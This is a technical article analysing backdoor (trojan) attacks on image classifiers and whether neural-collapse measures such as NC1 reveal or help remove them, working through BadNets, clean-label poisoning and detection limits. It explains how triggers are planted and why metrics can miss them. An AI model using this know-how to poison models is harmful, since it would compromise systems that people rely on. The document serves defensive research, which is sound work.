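# Neural collapse as a signal of trojaned neural networks, and its use in removing trojans

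## Trojan attacks and neural collapse

In a neural network that classifies images, the layers before the last together turn the image x into a vector of numbers, g(x), called its features. The last layer has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and gives that class the score w_k · g(x) + b_k. The network outputs the class with the highest score. A small network for reading handwritten digits may have 512 features and ten weight vectors of the same length, one for each digit.

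A trojan, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. A trigger, such as a small sticker in an image, switches it on. Neural collapse, a concept from deep learning theory, is a regular arrangement that a network's features and final-layer weights tend towards when training goes on for long enough, without anyone designing it. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) proposed that a trojan disturbs this arrangement and that restoring it helps to remove the trojan.

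### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what is still the usual example in *BadNets* (Tianyu Gu of New York University, not the Xihe Gu of the 2024 paper). They started from a system that finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs, changed the labels of those images to "speed limit", and trained the network on the doctored and ordinary images together. They changed only the training data, not the network's design.

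The resulting network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained honestly. The team also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

BadNets considers a customer who pays somebody else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on held-back images is high enough. Those images contain no stickers, so the check misses the trojan. However, average accuracy doesn't show the drop on genuine speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker wanted stop signs to receive. Accuracy on that class fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb.

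A trojan can also reside in a network's early layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took a network trojaned on American traffic signs, kept its early layers, and retrained all the later ones from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The trigger still lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 percentage points in an untrojaned network retrained the same way.

The target class is the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to inputs with the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, but studies calculate it over different sets of samples. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, divides the number of altered samples by the size of the whole training set. Gu and colleagues instead take each sample outside the target class and, with a fixed probability, add the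 trigger and move the sample to the target class. With ten equal classes and a probability of 10%, about 9% of the whole training set and about 47% of the target class end up with the trigger.

### Altered labels and correct labels

An image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is obviously mislabelled. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images could be found. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. A person inspecting the 300 worst-fitting images would have found about 20 of the poisoned ones, enough to reveal the attack.

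An attacker can avoid wrong labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class. The network can recognise a bird without the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger during training. The attacker must first make the images harder for the network to recognise, so that it relies on the trigger, while a human still sees a bird. One of Turner and colleagues' methods uses a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. Another adds a small distortion that confuses a separately trained classifier.

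The literature calls the attack with false labels "dirty-label" and the one with true labels "clean-label". A dirty-label attack adds images of other objects to the target class, and the network must learn to treat them as members, whereas after a clean-label attack the class still contains only images of its own objects, some of them distorted. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences have been tested only against dirty-label attacks, and the attacks that Gu and colleagues describe are also dirty-label.

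Researchers judge a trojan by a pair of numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, in the definition of Turner and colleagues, is

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | true class of x ≠ target class ],

where f is the network and T is the operation that adds the trigger. The condition after the bar matters. Without it, a perfectly honest and accurate classifier with ten equally common classes would score 10%, simply because it recognises the target class when it sees it. An attacker wants both numbers high. A defender who cleanses a network wants to keep clean accuracy where it was and bring the attack success rate close to zero.

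### What happens after the last training error

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's class probabilities are from the correct labels. A large network usually reaches a point where it classifies every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero, because the network could give the right class a higher probability, and in modern practice training continues. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the training after this point the terminal phase and recorded how the features change during it.

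They trained three network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data). Every class in a dataset had the same number of images, in some cases because they had trimmed the dataset. In practice, they took the terminal phase to start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet), because some of the datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never fit. Across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, they saw the same drift towards an arrangement with four properties.

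For example, when an untampered network is trained well to classify stop, speed-limit and warning signs, the features of each class form a loose cloud early in training. The centre of each cloud is the class mean, the average of the features of all samples with that label. As training continues, the clouds shrink towards their centres, until two different photographs of stop signs produce nearly the same features. Papyan and colleagues call this variability collapse, or NC1.

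The three class means also move, and end up equally far from their common centre, in directions 120 degrees apart. This is NC2. The arrangement is the three-class case of a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, which consists of K vectors of equal length, with a cosine of −1/(K−1) between every pair. To derive this value, suppose K vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, which must be zero, so c = −1/(K−1). For three classes c is −1/2, which gives an angle of 120 degrees. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely more than 90 for a hundred, but no other arrangement with equal lengths and equal angles can spread the classes further apart.

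In NC3, the final layer's weight vectors turn until each one points along the mean of its own class, and the weights match the class means up to a common scale. In NC4, the network in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the features of the new image. In the three-sign picture, each sign gets an equal wedge of the plane, and no two classes are easier to confuse than any other two.

Collapse is a matter of degree. It begins before the training error reaches zero and a network can show more or less of it, so the useful question is how far a given network has got. (It also has nothing to do with "model collapse", the decay of generative models trained on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

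Whether neural collapse benefits a network is less clear than it seemed in 2020. Papyan and colleagues credited it with improving generalisation. In their table, test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, typically by a third of a percentage point. It fell in the other three, two of them on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) described several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse results on test data, and an example in which features collapsed on training images but not on test images. Weak collapse therefore does not necessarily mean that a network performs poorly or contains a trojan.

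### Why a trojan might weaken collapse

In a fully collapsed network, swapping the labels of any two classes leaves the geometry unchanged. A trojan is asymmetric by design, because the network must assign any input carrying a small mark to one particular class. In the sign example, only the speed-limit cluster has to include images from another class, the stop signs with stickers. Gu and colleagues hypothesised that this asymmetry conflicts with the symmetry of neural collapse, and that training on poisoned data should leave a network measurably less collapsed than training on clean data.

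This argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof. A network with enough capacity could in principle map a stop sign with a sticker to the same point as the speed-limit signs. All four properties would then hold, and the trojan would work perfectly. Poisoning of this kind also enlarges the target class and shrinks the others, so in the ten-class case above the target class ends up slightly more than twice the size of each of the others. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse on datasets with equal classes, so this imbalance alone could cause some of the disturbance. Only measurement can show what training actually does. Gu and colleagues leave a theory of the effect to future work, and their measurements are uneven. The spread within classes rises steeply with the poison rate on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, but not consistently on the other datasets.

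### What a defender holds, and what it allows

Abad and colleagues divide defence against trojans into finding poisoned samples, detecting a trojan in a model, and removing it. A method that suits one of these tasks may be useless for another because the defender lacks the data it needs.

Finding poisoned samples requires access to the poisoned training set. The defender has typically gathered data from untrusted sources and wants to know which samples to discard. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a well-known method, in which the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then compares the features of all the samples that share a label. If an attacker has tampered with that label, it contains both genuine samples and samples with the trigger. These two populations overlap in the raw images but separate in the features, because the trigger is such a strong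 clue to the label that the network amplifies it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the steps: the defender computes the mean feature vector for each label, then uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to tell the poisoned samples from the rest. When a label contains two separate populations, the features of that class also fail to gather at their mean.

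Someone who has bought or downloaded a finished model usually lacks its training data and must decide whether to trust the model at all. TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on this case and left the search for poisoned samples largely outside its initial scope. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It needs no images, but works best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input pattern that would set off a trojan. It takes far more computation and was arguably more successful. Either method can miss a trojan. False alarms were also a serious problem, because a network that is merely bad at one class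 can look much like a trojaned one.

Cleansing changes a model that may be trojaned so that any trojan stops working, without first determining whether there is one. It usually needs some clean samples. Gu and colleagues by default use clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, or 1% in a harder test. Their method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a perfectly symmetric one and retrains the rest of the network on those images. Reese and colleagues warn that a defender should expect cleansing to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if the model had no trojan, and that no one can be certain afterwards that a trojan is completely gone.

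Measurements of collapse also differ in the data they require. Gu and colleagues define within-class spread over the poisoned training set, with triggered samples counted under their false label. A defender who has only the weights cannot compute this figure, and one with a handful of clean images can compute only a version that omits the triggered samples. A defender can compute the lengths and angles of the final layer's weight vectors without any data. Gu and colleagues use this geometry to remove trojans and leave building a detector to future work.

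## How NC1 is calculated and what a trigger can do to it

NC1 compares how widely features scatter around their own class mean with how far apart the class means are. The effect of a dirty-label trojan on NC1 depends on where the network places the features of triggered images and on whether the person measuring NC1 has those images.

### From features to one number

With a single feature, the scatter of a class is its variance: take each sample's deviation from the class mean, square it, and average the squares. With 512 features, each deviation g(x) − μ_k is a column of 512 numbers, where μ_k is the mean of class k. Multiplying the column by its transpose (the same numbers written as a row) gives a 512-by-512 table of products. The average of these tables over the class is its covariance matrix S_k, which records the scatter in every direction. The within-class covariance of the whole model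 is the average over the K classes:

S_W = (1/K) (S_1 + … + S_K)

The between-class covariance treats the class means in a similar way. Gu and colleagues average the K class means to get a global mean μ_G, subtract it from each class mean to get m_k = μ_k − μ_G, and calculate

S_B = (1/K) (m_1 m_1ᵀ + … + m_K m_Kᵀ)

where ᵀ marks the transpose. The standard definition of NC1 is then

NC1 = (1/K) trace(S_W S_B⁺)

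The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and S_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S_B. Multiplying by S_B⁺ is the matrix version of dividing by the spread between classes. S_B has no ordinary inverse here because it is zero in some dimensions. In a digit classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the ten vectors m_k add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions, and S_B is zero in the other 503. The pseudoinverse inverts S_B in the nine dimensions and is zero in the rest.

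NC1 therefore doesn't measure scatter in directions along which the class means don't differ. This is often reasonable, because if the final layer's weights have lined up with the class means, as NC3 describes, scatter in those directions doesn't affect the scores.

Gu and colleagues average within each class first and then over classes, so every class has the same weight whatever its size. A common alternative averages over all samples, which gives larger classes more weight. In the earlier example with ten equal classes and a poisoning probability of 10%, the target class has 19% of all samples after poisoning, so a disturbance there would count almost twice as much under the alternative.

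### A transpose where the pseudoinverse should be

The November 2024 and March 2025 versions of the paper by Gu and colleagues both print the formula with S_Bᵀ in place of S_B⁺. S_B is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing. Read literally, the printed formula multiplies the two kinds of spread instead of dividing one by the other.

If all of a network's features double in length and the final layer's weights halve, every score stays the same, but both covariances become four times as large. With the pseudoinverse, these two factors cancel and NC1 doesn't change, but with the transpose in the printed formula, it becomes sixteen times as large. The printed formula also gives a higher number when the class means move apart and the clusters stay the same size, even though that is stronger collapse.

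This is probably a typesetting error, since many papers mark the pseudoinverse with a dagger that looks like a T. Gu and colleagues describe the measure as the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means, which fits only the pseudoinverse. They also credit the measure to earlier work by Han, Papyan and Donoho. Still, the printed formula leaves some doubt about what their code calculated. If the code used the transpose, part of any difference between their clean and trojaned models could come from the length of the features alone.

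Even with the pseudoinverse, no single value of NC1 separates normal networks from suspicious ones. Gu and colleagues note that the degree and speed of collapse vary strongly with the network's design and the dataset, and say this is why collapse is difficult to use for detecting trojans.

### A triggered subgroup in the target class

Let p be the share of the target class that carries the trigger after a dirty-label attack. If the genuine images have mean μ and the triggered images have mean μ + d, then d is the displacement between the two groups, and the mean of the whole class is

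(1 − p)μ + p(μ + d) = μ + pd

The class mean has moved by pd. Measured from this new mean, the genuine group lies at −pd and the triggered group at (1 − p)d. Weighting each group by its size, the two offsets contribute

(1 − p)p² ddᵀ + p(1 − p)² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ

to the covariance of the class, on top of the scatter inside each group. If that inner scatter is the same in both groups, S_W gains p(1 − p)ddᵀ/K, because it averages over K classes.

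The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when half of the target class carries the trigger. Beyond that the triggered images dominate the class, and the genuine ones become the minority that lies off to one side. Poison rates that sound low can go well past the peak. If the classes start out equal and the attacker moves each outside sample to the target class with probability δ, then

p = δ(K − 1) / (1 + δ(K − 1))

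With 100 classes, a δ of 1% makes p about 0.5. A δ of 5% makes p about 0.83, which lowers p(1 − p) from about 0.25 to 0.14. So if the displacement stays the same, adding more poison can increase the spread by less.

Gu and colleagues found that NC1 rises steeply with the poison rate on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs with 43 classes. If the classes were equal in size, which they aren't, p(1 − p) would fall from about 0.22 at a poison rate of 5% to about 0.10 at 20%, so two groups at a fixed distance can't explain a rise over that range. Either the groups moved further apart as the poison rate went up, or the scatter inside them or the distances between class means also changed.

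A small example shows the sizes involved. Take a network with one feature and two classes, with means at −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.01 within each class. Then S_W is 0.01, S_B is 1, and

NC1 = ½ × 0.01 / 1 = 0.005

Let the class at +1 be the target, and let triggered images make up half of it, roughly the share in the ten-class case above. Suppose they sit at 0.6, which is 0.4 nearer the other class. The target mean moves to 0.8. The variance of the target class becomes 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.05, and averaging with the other class gives S_W = 0.03. The two means are now 1.8 apart instead of 2, so S_B falls to 0.9² = 0.81, and

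NC1 = ½ × 0.03 / 0.81 ≈ 0.0185

This is 3.7 times the original value. Most of the increase comes from S_W, which has tripled. The smaller distance between the class means raises the tripled value by about another quarter.

The direction of the displacement matters as much as its size. The network could have a second feature, also with a variance of 0.01, on which the two classes have the same mean. If the triggered images move by 0.4 along this feature and stay at +1 on the first, NC1 is 0.00505. The target class splits into the same two groups, just as far apart, but NC1 hardly changes.

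### Which images go into the measurement

The same trojaned network can have very different NC1 values, depending on which images it is given and how they are labeled. The table continues the one-feature example.

| Position of the triggered images | Images in the measurement | S_W | S_B | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | All | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | All, with triggered images in the target class | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.0185 |
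| 0.6 | Clean images only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 (on the clean mean) | All, with triggered images in the target class | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 (on the clean mean) | All, with triggered images under their true label | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.117 |

The value of 0.0185 corresponds to the way Gu and colleagues measure NC1. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2023) likewise describes NC1 in terms of training samples, which include the poisoned samples when the network is trojaned.

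A user who has downloaded the network and has a few clean images would measure an NC1 of 0.005, the same as for an untrojaned network, even though the trojan works. The trojan can change NC1 on clean images only if training on the poisoned data has moved their features too. If the features of genuine images in the target class had shifted from 1 to 0.9, NC1 on clean images would be about 0.0055, a rise of about a tenth. The user would struggle to notice that without an untrojaned copy of the network for comparison. The user's images are also unlikely to be the training images, and a network can collapse on its training images without doing so on new ones.

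If the triggered images have collapsed onto the clean mean of the target class, NC1 is 0.005 even when calculated on the complete poisoned training set, although the trojan works perfectly.

The last row of the table assumes that triggered images make up a tenth of the other class and that someone has restored their true labels. A tenth of that class then overlaps the target class, and NC1 rises to 0.117. With true labels, the trojan is easier to see when the triggered images merge more completely with the target class. But a defender who can tell which labels are false has already found the poisoned samples and has little need for NC1.

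### One disturbed class among many

NC1 is an average over classes, and poisoning of this kind puts the triggered images in only one of them. A per-class value keeps the classes apart:

NC1_k = (1/K) trace(S_k S_B⁺)

The global NC1 is the average of these K values. In the example with triggered images at 0.6, the target class has a value of about 0.031 and the other class about 0.006. Their average, 0.0185, does not show that the target class is five times as spread out as the other.

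The global NC1 value still rises clearly with two classes, but the same disturbance raises it less when there are more classes. If one class in ten becomes five times as spread out and the others stay the same, the average rises by 40%, ignoring the small change in S_B. If it is one class in a hundred, the average rises by 4%, which could be less than the difference between two clean training runs. A per-class value would show the fivefold increase in both cases.

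Dilution doesn't explain the uneven results of Gu and colleagues, however. It should make a trojan easier to see on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, than on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. But they found a clear rise on GTSRB and no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

A per-class value has its own weakness, because classes can differ in spread even without a trojan. A class of near-identical objects will tend to form a tighter cluster than a class of varied ones. A defender would need to know how much spread is normal for each class, or at least how much spread normally varies between classes.

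### Two predictions about the triggered images

The symmetry hypothesis of Gu and colleagues suggests that there will be a lasting gap between the genuine and the triggered images. The network must override strong evidence about what each triggered image shows, so the triggered images may well stop short of the target mean or take longer to reach it.

The unconstrained features model, which theorists use to explain why neural collapse happens, leads to the opposite expectation. The model leaves out the network's earlier layers and treats the feature vector of each training sample as a free variable that training can place anywhere. A sample with label k then contributes two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

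loss(Wh + b, k) + (λ/2) ‖h‖²

Here h is the sample's feature vector, W and b are the weights and constants of the final layer, and the loss is cross-entropy. The second term, with λ above zero, penalises long feature vectors. For any fixed final layer, this expression is a strictly convex function of h, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The position of that point depends on the label k and on nothing else about the image, because the pixels don't appear in the expression.

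At the optimum, then, all samples with the same label have the same feature vector, whether they are genuine speed-limit signs or stop signs with stickers. The displacement d and the scatter inside both groups are zero, so NC1 is also zero as long as the class means remain distinct. This argument does not require the labels to be correct. Sufficiently wide networks collapse even when trained on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, a far worse corruption than a trojan.

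The model's weakness is its central assumption that each image's features can be set separately. A real network calculates them from the pixels, with the same weights for every image, so two images that look almost alike tend to get similar features unless training separates them. The model also describes the lowest point of the loss and doesn't guarantee that a network will get there in a few hundred epochs. Both predictions could therefore be partly right, with the features of triggered images still moving toward the target mean when training stops.

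Longer training would help to distinguish them. Gu and colleagues report that measures of collapse often fall more slowly in trojaned models than in clean ones, and often settle at a higher value. Slower collapse alone is compatible with the unconstrained features model, but a gap that persisted however long training continued would be harder to reconcile with it.

### Triggered images close to the target mean

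*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) also starts from neural collapse but draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Gu and colleagues. If collapse pulls every sample with a given label towards one point, it should pull the poisoned samples there too, which should make the trojan harder to find.

The theoretical part of the study uses kernel ridge regression, a method that serves as an exact model of very wide networks. Its output for an input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training samples. Suppose that the poisoned samples form a tight cluster and that a new input with the trigger lies at a distance r from it. Let similarity fall off with distance as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a fixed length scale. If the cluster changes the output by Δf, the squared slope that it creates at the new input is

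(r²/ℓ⁴) (Δf)²

When r is much smaller than ℓ, the change in output is close to its maximum and the slope is close to zero. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. A defender who checks for trojans by looking for unusual slopes or curvature would find very little, even though the trigger works.

To check whether real networks come near this regime, Granziol trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1% and compared the features of clean and triggered images. For clean images, the feature means of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 from the clean mean of the target class. With the trigger added, these means lay only 1.1 to 1.8 away. The features of triggered images were also more tightly packed, with 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of those of clean images from the same class.

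The trigger therefore moved images toward the target mean, as the unconstrained features model would suggest, but only most of the way. Adding the trigger moved even genuine images of the target class by 1.9, which suggests that triggered images form a separate cluster beside the clean one.

Whether such a group would raise NC1 depends on how wide the clean cluster is. Genuine images of the target class had a spread of 2.2 around their mean. Granziol's figures for displacement and spread imply that the triggered images of the other nine classes lay a root-mean-square distance of about 1.9 from that mean. On average they were slightly closer to the centre of the target class than its own members were, so adding them to the class would slightly reduce its total spread.

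The derivation above shows that a trojan can produce a separate, displaced group without making its class more spread out. The displacement adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to the covariance of the target class, but if the triggered group is tighter than the genuine one, the scatter inside the groups falls, possibly by more than the displacement adds. This is only a rough guide to NC1, because NC1 gives more weight to some directions than to others. Also, at a poison rate of 1%, the triggered images make up less than a tenth of the target class.

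In Granziol's figures, the spread of the clean classes ranged from 1.8 to 2.6, and the target class, at 2.2, was in the middle. A defender comparing per-class values on clean images would have had no reason to pick out the target class.

These measurements come from a single trojaned network that was far from fully collapsed, since the spread within its classes was more than a third of the distance between many of them. They compare clean and triggered images inside that network, so they don't show whether a network without a trojan would have collapsed further, as the symmetry hypothesis predicts. Granziol leaves open how much the remaining gap between the groups affects the theory. The theory strictly requires new triggered images to lie close to the poisoned training images, and the tight packing of the triggered images is better evidence for that than their distance from the clean mean.

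Another of Granziol's experiments bears indirectly on the effect of long training. It tested a defence that penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, in runs with a poison rate of 2% and 90 epochs of training. Making the penalty ten times stronger cut the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6%, but also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. With the strong penalty and 450 epochs, accuracy recovered to 79.1%, but the attack success rate climbed back to 70.7%, and it also rose with longer training at the weaker penalties. Granziol didn't track collapse in these runs, so they don't directly test either prediction, but the extra training, which normally strengthens collapse, didn't help remove the trojan.

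## Other reasons why collapse can be weak

A clean network can also have a high NC1 if the task has many classes, training stopped early, some labels are wrong, or the classes differ in size. A dirty-label attack creates the last two conditions by adding wrong labels and enlarging the target class. Part of the weaker collapse in a trojaned network could therefore have little to do with the trigger.

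### Many classes and hard images

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured collapse on the training data of ordinary image classifiers. These included VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the target dataset. The paper reports NC1 divided by the number of classes, so the table shows its values multiplied by that number to match the usual definition.

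| Dataset | Classes | NC1, VGG-13 | NC1, fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 with coarse labels | 20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.42 | 7.44 |

The highest value is about 90 times the lowest. It is also higher than the 5.06 that Gu and colleagues measured in their most heavily poisoned GTSRB network. (Their untrojaned CIFAR-100 network had an NC1 of 0.89, close to the 0.79 here, which suggests that their code did use the pseudoinverse.)

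Much of the increase with the number of classes is arithmetic. The second and third rows use the same photographs with coarser and finer labels, yet NC1 for VGG-13 differs by a factor of four. Suppose the K class means form a perfect simplex ETF of length ρ, and features scatter with variance σ² in each direction that separates the classes. Then

NC1 = (K − 1)²σ² / (Kρ²)

which is roughly Kσ²/ρ². With the same scatter relative to the length of the class means, a hundred classes give an NC1 twelve times as high as ten classes do. For VGG-13 this accounts for the whole difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet is a harder task than either, but its VGG-13 networks have the least scatter of all by this reckoning.

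The transformers differ more clearly in NC3, the mismatch between final-layer weights and class means. It ranges from 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers and from 0.03 to 0.13 in VGG-13, while the highest value among Gu and colleagues' trojaned networks was 0.24. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suspect that features left over from pretraining cause the transformers' higher values. Many downloaded models are fine-tuned from a larger one, so a defender would often encounter this kind of weak collapse.

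Some classes within a dataset are also harder than others. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on ImageNet with equal class sizes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified every image in its best class but only 16% of those in its worst. Features were more widely spread in hard classes than in easy ones, and the spread within classes did not vanish. A defender who looks for one class with unusual spread may therefore find only the hardest class.

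### Training that stops early

Papyan and colleagues found that collapse continues long after training error reaches zero, so NC1 depends on when training stops. Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reached zero training error after about 120 epochs, and most of the experiments used networks trained for 350 epochs. Stopping at 120 would have skipped nearly all of the terminal phase.

Stopping training early is common. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for instance, used a validation set to decide when to stop, which may have left some of their networks less collapsed than longer training would have made them. Since trojaned networks often collapse more slowly, an untrojaned network trained briefly can resemble a trojaned one trained for longer. The buyer of a finished model usually doesn't know how many epochs it was trained for.

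### Wrong labels

In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) studied how random labelling errors affect collapse. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets. Each training label had a probability of between 2.5% and 40% of being replaced by one drawn at random. They measured NC1 on test images and called this quantity dilation.

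They also measured how far the network had moved the corrupted training images away from their true class. For each image, they took the distance between its features and the mean features of test images from its true class. They call the sum of these distances memorization. As long as memorization was not too large, the square root of dilation grew roughly linearly with it.

Their explanation starts from the fact that images of the same kind of object look alike, so a network tends to give them similar features. If somebody has mislabelled a few birds as ships at random, nothing visible distinguishes those birds from the others. To fit the false labels, the network must pull individual images away from their near neighbours, and this makes it less consistent about where it puts other birds. Nguyen and colleagues express the trade-off for two classes as

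η‖h₂ − u₁‖ ≤ C·r / ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here η is the noise level, h₁ and h₂ are the two class means, and u₁ is the position of images from class 2 that are labelled 1. The spread of the correctly labelled images is r, and C is a constant. Moving the mislabelled images further from their true class requires a larger r. The straight-line relationship is an assumption based on the experiments. The theory covers only two classes, though tests with up to ten classes gave a similar but less tidy pattern.

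Nguyen and colleagues measure collapse on test images, whereas Gu and colleagues measure it on the training set. A large network can collapse on its training images even when all the labels are random, so label noise may affect NC1 much less there. Nguyen and colleagues expect memorization to spread out both sets, but add that a network can also memorize correctly labelled training images, which partly reverses the effect, though only on the training set. Label noise is therefore most likely to cause a false alarm for a defender who has only new, clean images.

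Accuracy helps to tell label noise from a trojan. In the larger experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, 70.9% at a noise level of 10%, and 52.5% at 30%. Noisy labels are drawn at random and sometimes match the true label, so at the 10% level only about 9% of labels are wrong. The trojaned road-sign network in the BadNets experiment lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary signs.

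This difference fits the memorization account. The trigger is a visible feature that the mislabelled images share, and it predicts their false label. The network can therefore learn one rule, "yellow square means speed limit", instead of memorizing thousands of exceptions. The rule also works on new images with the trigger and doesn't affect images without it. For the same number of false labels, a trojan should therefore disrupt the network's handling of clean images less than random errors do.

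In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues split off a random 2.5% to 20% of each class and gave each split-off group its own new label. The relabelled images from each class then shared a label but had no common mark. Dilation again rose with memorization, though less cleanly. Consistent labels are evidently not enough to prevent dilation, so the shared visible feature is the likely reason a trojan would behave differently.

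### How poisoning changes the class sizes

The expected class sizes after poisoning follow from the original sizes and the poison rate as Gu and colleagues define it. CIFAR-10 starts with 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 with 500. The official GTSRB training set has 39,209 images, with 210 to 2,250 per class. Its target class size after poisoning therefore depends on which sign is the target, so the table gives results for both the smallest and largest classes.

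| Dataset and poison rate | Target class before | Target class after | Each other class after | Share of target class with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 5,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 500 | 995 | 495 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 500 | 2,975 | 475 | 83% |
| GTSRB, 5% | 210 | 2,160 | 200 to 2,138 | 90% |
| GTSRB, 5% | 2,250 | 4,098 | 200 to 2,109 | 45% |
| GTSRB, 20% | 210 | 8,010 | 168 to 1,800 | 97% |
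| GTSRB, 20% | 2,250 | 9,642 | 168 to 1,776 | 77% |

Even a poison rate of 5% makes the target class in CIFAR-100 more than six times as large as any other. In GTSRB, the largest class is about 11 times the size of the smallest before poisoning, and roughly 50 times at a poison rate of 20%.

### What unequal classes do to the geometry

The unconstrained features model also applies to classes of unequal size. Its argument about spread doesn't involve class sizes, so NC1 should still approach zero if training continues long enough. The untrojaned networks of Gu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their GTSRB network had a much lower NC1 than their CIFAR-100 network (0.16 against 0.89), although the GTSRB classes were far from equal in size.

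The lengths of the vectors do depend on class size. Each sample has its own feature vector, but all the samples in a class share one weight vector. In a class of 9,500 samples, lengthening the weight vector and shortening the 9,500 feature vectors gives a smaller total penalty on vector length than doing the reverse. A large class should therefore have a long weight vector and a short class mean.

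The size of the effect can be worked out when the penalties on long vectors are very weak and the constants b_k are left out. The cheapest solution then gives each sample a score of 1 − 1/K for its own class and −1/K for every other class, up to a common scale. Let Z be the table of these scores, with a row for each class and a column for each sample. Of all the ways to write Z as weights times features, the one with the smallest total squared length satisfies

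W Wᵀ = (Z Zᵀ)^½

again up to scale. The diagonal of W Wᵀ contains the squared lengths of the weight vectors, and Z Zᵀ depends only on the class sizes. If the target class has a samples and every other class has b, then

(target length / other length)² = s / (√b + (s − √b)/(K − 1)²)

with s = √(b + (a − b)(K − 1)/K). For CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, the target-class weight vector comes out 19% longer than the others. The corresponding calculation for the features makes its class mean 16% shorter. For CIFAR-100 at 5%, the weight vector is 58% longer and the class mean 37% shorter. With many classes, the length of a weight vector grows roughly with the fourth root of the class size.

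Gu and colleagues report that in their CIFAR-10 networks, both the weight vector and the mean of the target class are shorter than those of the other classes. Imbalance can explain the shorter class mean, but at least in this model, it should make the weight vector longer. The short weight vector is therefore better evidence that the false labels or the trigger had an effect beyond imbalance. Genuine and triggered images may pull the weight vector in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out.

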